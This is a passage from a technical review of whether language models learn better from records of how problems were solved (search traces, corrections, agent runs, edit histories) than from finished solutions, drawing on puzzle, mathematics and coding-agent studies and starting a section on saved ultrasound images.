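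Part of the reason is that the 99% figure is an average over all quantities, most of them easy to classify. When the model had made a mistake, the classifier caught it only about 60% of the time. A missed error leads to a wrong answer, and a false alarm uses up a retry. The second attempt also comes from the same model in the same position, so it differs from the first only by chance. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a separate skill from detecting them. That may be right, but a perfect detector improved the results considerably, which suggests detection was a large part of the problem.

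Teaching the skill later was also difficult. The researchers took models trained on error-free data and fine-tuned them on retry data with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The models did not improve significantly, and the smallest sets of added weights made them worse. Full fine-tuning worked, but it needed about as much training as training a new model from scratch.

Real corrections are scarce, so the researchers also made artificial ones from error-free solutions. They took a quantity from later in the solution, inserted it early as a false start, and added the marker for going back. Some of these false starts were not errors, since the quantity could already have been computed. Even so, the average score across all tests rose from 91.8% to 95.5% with p = 0.1, but fell to 74.6% with p = 0.5.

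This suggests that people who have only finished solutions can generate some of the missing mistakes and corrections themselves. It probably works here because the problems have one dominant kind of mistake, which a program can imitate without understanding the text. The corrections are also unusually simple, because each false start lasts half a sentence and the right response is always to go back to the start of that sentence. By contrast, a developer who discovers after an hour that her theory was wrong has to work out how much to undo.

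*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a way to train models for longer detours. Some training examples continue a valid line of work, and others teach the model to backtrack when a branch breaks the puzzle's rules. A third set gives the model a short summary of the failed branch and has it resume from an earlier valid point. Training starts near the end of a solution, where little searching is needed, and gradually moves the starting point earlier.

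### Solutions that hide how anyone found them

For most published mathematics, no search program can supply the missing steps. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that the missing steps matter much more for hard problems than for easy ones. A textbook solution in school algebra lists the steps in roughly the order a student would take them, so learning to write the solution is close to learning how to find it.

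One example of a hard problem is the "windmill" from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one of a finite set of points, no three of which lie on the same line. It turns clockwise around that point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and this continues forever. Contestants had to decide whether some starting point and line would make every point a pivot infinitely often.

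The proof takes a few sentences. If the starting line has about half the points on each side, it keeps that division as it turns. Through any other point, we can draw a line that also halves the set, and at some moment the windmill is parallel to that line. Two parallel lines that divide the points in the same way must be the same line, so the windmill passes through the chosen point. Only a handful of more than 600 contestants found this proof. According to Xiang and colleagues, most tried standard tools that don't help here, such as the convex hull (the outline around the points), while those who succeeded experimented with the geometry.

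The difficult step is the first one. Nothing in the question suggests halving the points, and the reason for doing so appears only at the end of the proof. Xiang and colleagues write the process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

where q is the question, s₁ to sₙ are the published steps, a is the answer, and z₁ to z_K are the thoughts that nobody published. A model trained on published solutions has to predict s and a directly from q. In probabilities, that means

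p(s, a | q) = Σ p(s, a | z, q) · p(z | q), summed over possible sequences of thoughts z.

If a text includes the thoughts that led to a solution, each one may be fairly easy to predict from those before it. Otherwise, the model has to do the equivalent of summing over all the possible thoughts before writing its first word. A text in which a developer types a correct fix straight from the bug report, without running anything, poses the same difficulty. Ordinary chain-of-thought text, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, supplies the steps of the solution but not the thinking that led to them. Xiang and colleagues call that thinking, when it is written out, a Meta Chain-of-Thought.

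The argument is convincing about the windmill, but the evidence that it applies to language models in general is weaker. Xiang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 models wrote far more on harder competition problems than earlier models, whose solutions were about as long as human ones, and solved more of them. This fits the argument, but OpenAI also trained o1 differently, which could explain the result too.

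Their claim that published text seldom discusses failed approaches has more direct support. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to examine 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text. Backtracking and checking results were both infrequent, even though these collections are specifically meant to teach mathematical reasoning.

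### Many short attempts and a checker

A model that doesn't search can still be used to search if someone runs it many times. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, used this to make a fairer comparison than the original Countdown experiment. They trained one small model on the traces of a depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before going back. They trained another on just the correct solutions to puzzles the search had solved, so that both models saw the same number of solved puzzles. At test time, the first model wrote one long search. The second made many independent attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right. They compared the two models using the same amount of computation for each.

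The model trained on clean solutions did better on Countdown at every budget, but the model trained on traces did better on hard Sudoku boards, which had only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. Its lead on Sudoku shrank as the budget grew.

Qin and colleagues give two reasons for the Countdown result. The first is that the trace model learned the search program's weaknesses. It made many mistakes on the puzzles where the program had made many, whereas the clean-solution model solved most puzzles within ten attempts. The program solved only 57% of puzzles, which limited how well the trace model could do. Increasing the trace model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, while the clean-solution model kept improving as it grew. Training on traces from a mixture of 32 strategies raised the limit somewhat, but the resulting model still wasn't better than the clean-solution model.

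The second reason is that the traces spell out every operation, so the model learns to write down steps it could have worked out internally. When the researchers removed one step of look-ahead from each trace, the model trained on them performed about as well as the clean-solution model. It had still learned to backtrack, so the problem was partly how much of the search the traces recorded.

A model can revise its answer without writing any text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their internal states before answering multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for several steps and then switched to another. These cases had 34% higher accuracy than the rest, though this doesn't prove that switching caused the difference. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option most similar in meaning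 to the question, as one would expect if the model were rejecting a superficial match. The absence of written backtracking is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't revising.

Sudoku differs from Countdown mainly in depth. A failed Countdown attempt wastes three operations, so starting again loses little work. Solving a Sudoku means filling about 60 cells, and starting again throws away the correct ones along with the mistake. The search program also solved 98% of the Sudoku boards, so its traces were much better examples to learn from.

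Making many attempts also requires a way to pick out the right answer. In both games, a few lines of code can do that. Qin and colleagues leave harder cases to later work and suggest that those might need majority voting. A developer's test suite catches some errors but can pass code that has others. A sonographer has no equivalent program, and can't take 64 independent scans of the same patient and keep the best.

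Qin and colleagues then trained both models further on the same Countdown puzzles with reinforcement learning, which changed their ranking. The trace model improved at every budget and solved nearly 70% of test puzzles at the largest, well above the program it had learned from. Its mistakes no longer followed the program's, so it had found better ways to search. The clean-solution model became much better at solving puzzles in one attempt, reaching about 42%, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them stopped helping. Extra computation now helped the trace model more than the clean-solution model, the reverse of what happened before this training. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026), a theoretical study of learning to backtrack, is consistent with the trace model's large gain.

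Traces can therefore be useful even when they teach a poor strategy, as long as developers train the model further after it learns to imitate them. However, the experiments used very small models trained from scratch, so the results may not hold for large language models, which have already learned patterns of behavior in pretraining.

### Traces from the wrong maze

If traces help because they show a model how to search, a trace from the wrong problem should be useless or harmful. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always next explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. Each trace lists the cells the algorithm considered, including those off the final path, and the correct route comes after the trace.

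The researchers trained three models of about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes. One was trained on the routes alone, another on each maze's own trace and route, and the third on each maze's correct route with a trace from an unrelated maze. The table shows the percentage of new mazes for which each model produced a valid route. All three models were trained on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, and the other rows show results on different kinds of maze.

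| Test mazes | Routes only | Matching traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's algorithm | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Kruskal's algorithm | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Randomised depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The swapped traces worked about as well as the matching ones, and both worked far better than routes alone. But in a separate experiment with cave-like mazes, the swapped-trace model solved 89.1% of new mazes of the kind used in training, while the matching-trace model solved 56.2%. The swapped-trace model never produced a valid trace for the maze it was given, so it can't have been finding routes by carrying out the search it wrote down.

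Even the models with real traces didn't always search properly. A program checked every step of their traces against the rules of A*. On mazes that needed slightly longer searches than those in training, 61.7% of the correct routes followed a valid trace. The share was only 51.8% on mazes that needed the longest searches. Reinforcement learning on the cave-like mazes raised the matching-trace model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct routes with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

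In experiments that compare traces with solutions, then, a large gain from traces doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the search they record. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) suggests that what helps may be a consistent pattern in the training text. A smaller experiment supports this. Swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, and swapping nearly all of them brought it back up. But consistency alone doesn't explain why a model should need a trace from a different maze to solve the one it is given.

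The result also doesn't fully apply to the *Stream of Search* models. In the maze experiment, the route comes after the trace, so a model can produce it without using the trace. In Countdown, the solution is part of the trace, and a puzzle counts as solved only if the right operations appear in the search. A trace for another puzzle would contain the wrong numbers and the wrong answer. The *Stream of Search* models therefore had to explore combinations of the numbers they were given, even if they had learned to do so imperfectly.

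### Wrong answers with useful habits

The 2025 study by Gandhi and colleagues separated the method of a solution from its correctness. They first trained two pretrained models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked much more often than Llama, and it more often set subgoals and worked backwards from the target.

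The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples showing these habits, written by another language model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with the same habits but wrong final answers worked equally well. When the examples contained empty reasoning or meaningless placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama stayed at roughly 30 to 35%, so room to write more text wasn't enough.

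They got a similar result by changing the text Llama was trained on before reinforcement learning. Further training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four habits brought it up to Qwen's level, while similar text with few of them brought little improvement. This is probably the most direct evidence that a shortage of checking and backtracking in ordinary text can limit a model's improvement. But it comes from one puzzle game, and the training text was made from web pages that a language model had rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers.

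Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, using a model ten times larger and no reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 long solutions by another model, each with exploratory reasoning followed by a tidy explanation. They then damaged the examples in different ways. The scores are averages over four sets of competition-style mathematics problems.

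| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7% |
| Full reasoning, correct answers | 66.3% |
| Full reasoning, wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Tidy explanation only | 49.5% |

The last row is close to a direct test of learning from end products. Training on correct, detailed explanations with the exploration removed left the model worse off than no training. The examples may have taught the model to skip its own reasoning. Similarly, when Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen on empty reasoning, it stopped using its earlier habits. So the model may have got worse more because the training removed a useful habit than because of what tidy solutions fail to teach.

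The content still mattered somewhat. When Li and colleagues replaced every digit at random, the average score dropped to 2.7%. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise, because two of the test sets are short.

Li and colleagues successfully taught these habits with LoRA, which had failed in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The most likely explanation is that Ye and colleagues' models had not been trained on any corrections before fine-tuning, while the web text used to train large models contains many, even if they are uncommon. Fine-tuning a large model may then only need to make it use an existing skill more often.

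The corrupted-trace experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from the form of a trace. Swapped maze traces, which are orderly but irrelevant to the problem, still work, as do wrong answers reached by sensible steps. Shuffling the steps removes most of the benefit. Valmeekam and colleagues report that their maze results broadly held up when they fine-tuned a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference.

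### How much backtracking a larger model needs

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on solutions with a fixed number of mistakes, each followed by a recovery, then trained all of them with reinforcement learning. They varied the number of mistakes and found that the best number depended on the task. For Arc-1D, where the model infers a rule that transforms a row of cells, solutions without mistakes were best for all three models, which scored 90 to 94%. For Countdown, one mistake was best, with scores of 59 to 70%, compared with 38 to 39% for solutions without mistakes. Three mistakes were worse than none for two of the three models.

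For Sudoku, training on solutions with five mistakes worked best for the two Qwen models, and ten worked best for the Llama model. The best scores were low, at 27 to 32%, but still above the 10 to 14% from clean solutions. Training was also unstable, and the smaller Qwen model scored zero with either one or ten mistakes. In a repeat of the Countdown experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, one mistake again worked best, with a score of 47.6% against 35.2% for clean solutions.

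These scores are based on one attempt per puzzle, so they don't contradict Qin and colleagues' finding that many attempts from a model trained on clean solutions can beat a long search. They show that clean solutions can be the better training material, even for models that will later be trained with reinforcement learning, if the task is easy enough to solve directly.

Cai and colleagues also shuffled their examples between problems, moving the answers along with the reasoning, and training almost completely failed. In the maze experiment, where training succeeded, each problem kept its correct route. A model can apparently learn despite an irrelevant trace, but not when the answer belongs to another question.

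Large models may also be able to correct errors but not do it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed models the same mistakes both as someone else's work and as part of their own output. Most models corrected the mistakes much more reliably when they were presented as someone else's. The study links this to fine-tuning data that contains few words signalling a correction. When the researchers inserted such a word into a model's output, the model often fixed the error. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning made this ability usable but supervised fine-tuning did not. If so, clean training data may leave a large model able to recognise a mistake but unlikely to look for one in its own work.

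## Merged code without the work that led to it

In the puzzle experiments, one program could write both the search and the clean solution. Software has no equivalent program. Finished changes are abundant (*daVinci-Dev* estimates that GitHub has about 300 million public pull requests), but records of how people arrived at them are scarce. Developers of coding agents have tried several ways to restore the missing process, but it has been hard to tell whether doing so is what raised their models' scores.

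### What an agent does and what a merge keeps

Waitress, a web server written in Python, had a bug in how it handled headers, the short labelled values that web requests carry. It removed certain characters from the ends of those values even though the HTTP standard allows them. The merged fix deletes one line in task.py.

An agent working on this bug starts with the bug report and the code, and chooses each action based on the results so far. *daVinci-Dev* gives the usual order of work as locate, read, edit, test and revise. The agent might search the code for commands that strip characters, open each file that contains one, and write a test that sends a header ending in an affected character. It would then delete a line and run the test. If the test still failed, the agent would have to work out whether it had deleted the wrong line or whether a second line was also stripping the character.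 Agents repeat and reorder these steps, and a run can take a hundred of them.

| Step | What the agent does | What a merged pull request keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | Searches for files that might matter | The names of the files that changed |
| Read | Opens files, including irrelevant ones | The earlier contents of the changed files |
| Edit | Changes code, sometimes wrongly | The final change, in stages if the author saved several commits |
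| Test | Runs the code and reads the result | The tests in their final form, and sometimes logs of automatic checks |
| Revise | Responds to a failure | Changes made after a reviewer objected |

The last two steps lose the most information, because a merged pull request rarely includes the output of a failed test or the edit that caused the failure.

Keeping only merged pull requests also removes a larger share of some agents' attempts than of others'. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 9,428 closed pull requests by five coding agents in popular Python projects, which had rejected 2,135 of them. The rejected share ranged from 10% for OpenAI's Codex to 62% for Cognition's Devin.

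### Logged edits and invented ones

Google had less to reconstruct because it had been logging its programmers' work for decades. Google Research's *Safely repairing broken builds with ML* explains that the company stores a snapshot of the code whenever a programmer saves a file and a log whenever someone builds the program. Its engineers can therefore see when a build broke, which errors appeared and which edit fixed it.

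*Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023) describes how Google trained models on these logs using a method called DIDACT. Each training example has a state (the code), an intent (such as a compiler error or a reviewer's comment) and the action the programmer took in response. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer has deleted a parameter from a function, but other lines still refer to it. The current code alone doesn't show whether the deletion was an accident to reverse or the first part of a larger change to finish. With the recent edits as additional input, the model can remove the remaining references.

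Google put three DIDACT tools into internal use, and Maniatis and Tarlow report enthusiastic feedback from thousands of developers. They don't compare the model with one trained on finished code, so it is unclear how much the logs contributed. Google has continued to use the logs with newer models. According to Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google*, the logs show when programmers pasted in code and how they then corrected it. Few other organisations have similar logs.

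Researchers without such logs have tried generating the edits. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2024) introduced LintSeq, an algorithm that takes a finished program apart. It deletes a random line and runs a linter, a tool that checks code for errors without running it. If the deletion causes new errors, LintSeq also deletes the affected lines. For example, if it deletes the line that defines a variable, it also deletes every line that uses it. The algorithm repeats this until nothing is left, then reverses the order to get a sequence of insertions that builds the program without new linter errors at any step.

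Piterbarg and colleagues fine-tuned several models twice for the same number of steps, once on about 89,000 whole programs and once on edit sequences made from them. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a model with 150 million parameters scored 9.1% when trained on whole programs and 12.8% when trained on edits. A model with 400 million parameters scored 11.3% and 13.4%. Larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, gained an average of 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points from the edits on four benchmarks, though not every model improved on every benchmark. The order of the edits also affected the results, as the two small models scored nearly a third lower on HumanEval when the algorithm deleted lines at random without the linter than with LintSeq.

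This is a fairly clean comparison because both versions contain the same code, although the second was more varied because each program appeared in five different edit orders. But we learn little from it about the process that merging removes. Every line that LintSeq inserts is correct and stays in the program, so the model never trains on a deletion, a failed test or a change of mind. Piterbarg and colleagues acknowledge the lack of deletions and suggest adding real edits by people. The result suggests that the way training data presents finished code can matter even when it adds no information about how anyone wrote it.

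### Separate skills from finished changes

A merged pull request contains good answers to some narrower questions, such as which file to change and what to change in it. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases a training recipe on these answers. The recipe uses Agentless, a workflow in which software sets the order of the steps and the model answers one question at a time. The model has two roles. As a bug fixer, it picks a file and edits it. As a test writer, it picks a test file and adds a test that should fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

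Yang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from Alibaba, and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens. Around 50 billion came from merged changes rewritten as questions for the workflow, and 20 billion from sequences of commits. The remaining 80 billion came from 20 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and agent-like interaction, each used four times. Just over half of the training text was therefore synthetic. The team then fine-tuned the model on another model's reasoning and used reinforcement learning to improve its edits, rewarding them only when the tests passed.

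In the fixed workflow, the model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it wrote 40 fixes and 40 tests for each problem and chose the fix that did best on the tests. It solved 48.0% with one fix and one test per problem. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 5,016 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn it into an agent that chose its own steps. It then solved 48.6% in a single attempt.

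After all the earlier training, the model needed only 100 of these recorded runs to match the original Qwen model trained on all 5,016. This is good evidence that practising separate skills prepares a model for agent work, although the synthetic text and reinforcement learning may account for part of the benefit.

Yang and colleagues also examined when the agents succeeded. They used a language model to find the point in each run where the agent had completed its first fix but had not yet rerun its tests. Across three runs on each of the 500 problems, the agent built from the original Qwen model had a correct fix at that point in 484 runs, and in 94 more by the end. The agent with all the earlier training had a correct first fix in 605 runs, and a correct fix in 113 more by the end. First fixes therefore accounted for 121 of its 140 additional successes, as one might expect when the underlying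 examples are mostly correct changes. The share of initially wrong runs that ended with a correct fix also rose, from about 9% to 13%.

### Rebuilding a workflow from its result

*daVinci-Dev* (January 2026) criticises this approach for teaching the skills separately, because an agent has to combine them and use each result to decide what to do next. It instead turns each merged pull request into a document that resembles an agent's work from start to finish.

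The researchers built two collections. One contains 4 million pull requests (26.7 billion tokens) in many languages from the 10,000 most popular projects on GitHub. The other contains 6 million pull requests (41.9 billion tokens) that each change one to five Python files, from about 740,000 Python projects. Both exclude pull requests made by bots.

To rebuild a Python request, a program retrieves the earlier contents of the files that the finished diff changed. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, reads the finished change, writes a short summary of it and rewrites vague commit messages such as "fix". The program then puts these pieces in the order an agent might meet them. The list of files stands in for finding the files, their contents for reading them, and the summary and commit messages for thinking. The edits come last, as blocks of old text and their replacements, a format many agents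 use.

*daVinci-Dev* gives the Waitress fix as an example. The training document starts with the bug report and the title of the pull request, which already states that the program shouldn't strip the values. Next comes task.py, the only file shown. The model-written summary then identifies the faulty command, the commit message repeats the instruction to remove it, and the edit removes it. The fix therefore appears three times before the edit begins. An agent facing the original bug would have only the report and a whole repository to search.

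The rebuilt workflow is therefore still an end product in a different order. It contains no irrelevant files, failed tests or searches that found nothing. A model that had already seen the answer wrote the text between the steps, so the text explains the change but doesn't show how anyone could have discovered it. The general collection preserves somewhat more of the process because it includes developers' comments and reviews from before the merge.

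These documents lack feedback from running the code, so the researchers also recorded real agent runs. They rebuilt the software environment for individual pull requests and let GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, attempt each task up to four times with the usual agent tools. This produced 18,500 runs that passed the tests and 55,500 that didn't. They kept the failing runs for mid-training because these show an agent receiving error messages and trying to respond, but they included each passing run three times. Even so, failing runs made up slightly more than half of the tokens from this source.

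### What the scores support

The researchers tested different combinations of this data on Qwen2.5-72B, then fine-tuned some versions on one of two sets of agent runs. The weak set is the public collection of mostly Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs that Yang and colleagues used. The strong set is the 18,500 passing runs by GLM-4.6. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified solved, averaged over four evaluations, with a dash where *daVinci-Dev* reports no score.

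| Mid-training data | No fine-tuning | Weak fine-tuning | Strong fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Python pull requests | – | – | 56.5% |
| All pull requests | – | 46.4% | 58.2% |
| Real runs | 47.1% | – | – |
| Python pull requests and real runs | 54.8% | – | 57.8% |
| All pull requests and real runs | – | – | 58.5% |

In two of these comparisons, the rebuilt pull requests raised the score. Using them before weak fine-tuning added 8.4 points, and combining the Python pull requests with the real runs added 7.7 points without fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that a model learns how to interact with its environment from the runs, and gains knowledge and varied examples of code changes from the pull requests. They also credit keeping the files and edits together in each document.

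The strong fine-tuning results make the second explanation doubtful. With strong fine-tuning, the larger model scored 56.5% when mid-trained on Python pull requests alone, no better than the 56.6% it scored without any mid-training. The smaller 32-billion-parameter model scored 52.9% with that mid-training and 53.0% without any. The Python collection is the one the researchers formatted to look most like an agent's work. If that format taught something that ordinary agent runs didn't, some benefit should have remained.

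Adding the general collection raised scores by 1.7 points on the larger model and 1.2 on the smaller. Its documents look less like an agent's work because they show changes as conventional diffs, but they cover more languages and include real discussions between developers. They also increase the amount of training by more than half. The added languages, the discussions or the extra training could explain the improvement. The differences are also small. The 1.6-point gain from all the pull requests after strong fine-tuning is eight problems out of 500, and Singhal and colleagues caution that differences of one or two points on agent benchmarks can come from chance variation between runs.

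Most of the gain seems to have come from the real runs. Fine-tuning the original model on the 18,500 passing runs, with no pull requests, gave 56.6%. Mid-training on both the Python requests and the real runs gave 54.8%, despite using more than 60 times as much text. Mid-training on real runs alone reached only 47.1%, and the reason is less obvious. That data included the failing runs, and the model saw each passing run three times, compared with five times in fine-tuning. Mid-training also taught the model to predict its tools' output in addition to its own actions. Singhal and colleagues found that this lowered a different model's final score from 37.8% to 27.5%, so it may be part of the explanation.

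The comparison with Kimi-Dev is also less decisive than it first appears. With weak fine-tuning, the model trained on the *daVinci-Dev* pull requests scored 46.4%, and the mid-trained Kimi-Dev model scored about 46.0% (the researchers read this figure off a graph). The rebuilt workflows therefore matched the separate skills with less than half as many tokens, a real gain in efficiency if the two datasets are otherwise comparable. With strong fine-tuning, the final Kimi-Dev model reached 56.2%, slightly below the original Qwen model with the same fine-tuning. The final Kimi-Dev model had already been through reinforcement learning for the fixed workflow, which may have made it harder to adapt. Still, in both projects, pull requests helped a lot when the recorded runs were few or weak and very little when they were good and plentiful.

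### Separating the process from the content

An experiment that isolates the effect of process would have to keep everything else the same. It could train copies of one model on three versions of the same pull requests: the code and the diff alone, the rebuilt workflow, and a recording of a person or an agent solving the same problem without seeing the fix. *daVinci-Dev* has no version with only the code and the diff, and its recordings cover a much smaller set of tasks than its rebuilt workflows.

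A workflow is longer than the diff inside it, so if both models are given the same number of tokens, the one given workflows gets fewer pull requests. Researchers would need to run this comparison both with equal tokens and with equal numbers of pull requests.

The text written by a language model needs its own control, because Qwen3-235B's summaries could contain useful programming knowledge even if their place in the workflow made no difference. One test would be to keep every sentence but move the summaries after the edits, or to shuffle the steps. If the altered documents worked equally well, as swapped traces did in the maze experiments, the benefit wouldn't come from the order of the steps. All the models would then need the same fine-tuning, repeated several times because the expected differences are small. Evaluations should also count how often each model recovers after a failed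 test, since models that solve the same number of problems can differ in this.

The closest experiment so far is in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, where Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 300,000 repositories. One version trained on the raw code. A second trained on imaginary accounts of how each repository was built. A language model wrote these accounts after seeing the finished repository, and included a plan, requests to read files, and reasoning before each new file. A program then replaced the files in the accounts with the real ones. A third version trained on accounts whose reasoning the researchers had refined to make the real code easier to predict. In each case, repository data made up 12% of the 20 billion training tokens.

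On HumanEval, the model trained on raw code scored 34.76%, the one trained on the accounts scored 36.59%, and the one trained on the refined accounts scored 37.20%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the largest difference is four problems. On APTBench, which tests skills that agents need but doesn't run the model as an agent, the scores were 29.02%, 30.10% and 29.65%, in the same order. The gains are somewhat more impressive because a refined account was about two and a half times as long as the raw code, so the same number of tokens covered fewer repositories.

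Zeng and colleagues see this as evidence that learning the process is better than memorising finished code. Their data hold the repositories constant, which is a clear advance. But every file in the accounts is correct as soon as the imaginary programmer writes it, so the accounts contain planning and no debugging. The reasoning also came from another language model, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of that model's explanations from the benefit of seeing the steps in order.

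### Finished code in later training recipes

Training on finished code can help agents even when the code isn't made to imitate an agent's work. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, removed functions from Python files and trained models to fill the gaps. They argue that a program that calls a function and continues from a result computed elsewhere is much like an agent that calls a tool and continues from its output. They chose complicated functions that a reader could still work out from the surrounding code.

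With identical training on agent runs, the extra stage raised scores on SWE-bench Verified from 15.0% to 17.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 26.2% to 29.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Two further combinations of model and agent training gained 3.2 and 5.3 points. These gains are similar in size to many of those from rebuilt pull requests, though the extra stage used only 2.6 billion tokens and no development history. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the reasoning and the replacement functions that the models learned to produce, and Wang and colleagues used the original functions only to select the best answers, so the gains don't come purely from finished code.

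In Singhal and colleagues' comparison, natural software records without agent runs raised the SWE-bench Verified score by less than a point after full fine-tuning. With a shorter fine-tuning stage, they lowered the score from 57.1% to 56.1%.

Their other measurements are more favorable to finished work. Across six harnesses, the programs that give an agent its tools and instructions, training on natural records alone raised the model's average score from 48.1% to 49.9%, and adding agent runs raised it to 59.8%. The records also improved a skill that matters in long jobs. On a test of reconstructing a file from its history of changes, a model trained without commit data got 1.3% exactly right, while a model that used such data for half of its training got 29.8%. Histories of changes can evidently teach a model to keep track of code, even if they don't teach it to find a bug.

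Other model developers have moved towards using a merged change to set up a task. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes turning merged pull requests into environments where an agent can run the code. For a bug fix, the agent has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the others, and the result is used as a reward for reinforcement learning. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports building more than a million runnable tasks from code repositories, letting an agent attempt each one, and keeping valid and complete runs for mid-training. In both cases, an agent supplies the missing process by doing the work again, though it may work quite differently from the original programmer.

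*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) uses the merged fix to guide an agent's work instead of training a model to imitate the fix directly. A language model works backwards from the fix to list the facts a developer would have needed to discover, such as where a value comes from or what a test prints. An agent that can't see the fix then attempts the task, while the system uses the list to choose among next steps and occasionally redirect the agent. Models trained on 1,800 runs produced this way scored up to 10.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than models trained on runs that had only passed the tests.

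The *daVinci-Dev* and Kimi-Dev scores were below the frontier even when they were published. Yang and colleagues' own table from 2025 lists GPT-5 at 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, well above the 58.5% that *daVinci-Dev* reported the following January. Both projects started from Qwen2.5, an older general model, so their scores are useful for comparing training data but are poor evidence of what agents can do. By October 2026, the larger of Singhal and colleagues' open models had reached 74.3%, of which mid-training contributed only 1.4 points.

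The same model solved only 15.7% of DeepSWE, a harder benchmark of long programming tasks. Its creators wrote the tasks from scratch, so there were no merged fixes that could have been in the model's training data. Mid-training made more difference there, raising the score from 11.7%. Singhal and colleagues didn't repeat that test without the agent runs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from finished code.

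## Images that clinicians chose to save

The process behind a saved medical image is easier to recover than the work behind a merged code change, because a recorder can capture the screen while the clinician works. Developers of coding agents have had to reconstruct that work or have another agent repeat it. With screen recordings, researchers can test one model on good and poor views of the same spot in the same patient, a cleaner comparison than any of the software studies could make.

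### From thousands of frames to a few images

For the routine scan halfway through pregnancy, British guidelines list the standard views that a sonographer must save. Each is a specific cross-section, such as the one through the head used to measure head circumference. For *SonoNet*, Baumgartner, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2017) collected 2,638 recordings of whole scans, which on average lasted over 13 minutes and contained more than 20,000 frames. A sonographer who saves 13 stills from such a scan keeps about one frame in 1,500. Day, Venturini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence* that British rules don't require sonographers to keep any video.

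Endoscopists photograph the stomach similarly. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Endoscopic Diagnosis of Gastric Cancer* (Su, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that European guidelines recommend at least ten photographs and a Japanese protocol requires at least 22. By comparison, ten minutes of video at 30 frames per second contains 18,000 frames.

Clinicians save images to document what they found and to take measurements, so they wait for a clear view. But a program that runs during the examination receives every frame, including those the clinician would not have saved.

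A model trained only on saved views may have no way to reject a frame. Image classifiers usually convert a score aₖ for each category k into a probability:

pₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σ exp(aⱼ), summed over all categories j

These probabilities always add up to 1, so if the only categories are 13 standard views, the model has to divide all of the probability among them, even for a frame that shows only shadow. This is harmless when someone has already picked out the standard views, as in some earlier work that Baumgartner and colleagues describe.

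SonoNet therefore had a fourteenth category, called background. To fill it, the researchers picked 50 random frames from each training video and 200 from each test video. They used only moments when the picture was changing, because sonographers hold the probe fairly still once they are near a good view. This gave them over 100,000 background images each for training and testing, compared with 27,731 saved images of standard views.

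The test contained about 24 background frames for every standard view, a ratio Baumgartner and colleagues consider realistic. At that ratio, a detector that recognised every standard view but mistook 5% of background frames for standard views would produce more false alarms than correct detections. SonoNet's average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, was 0.798 out of a maximum of 1.

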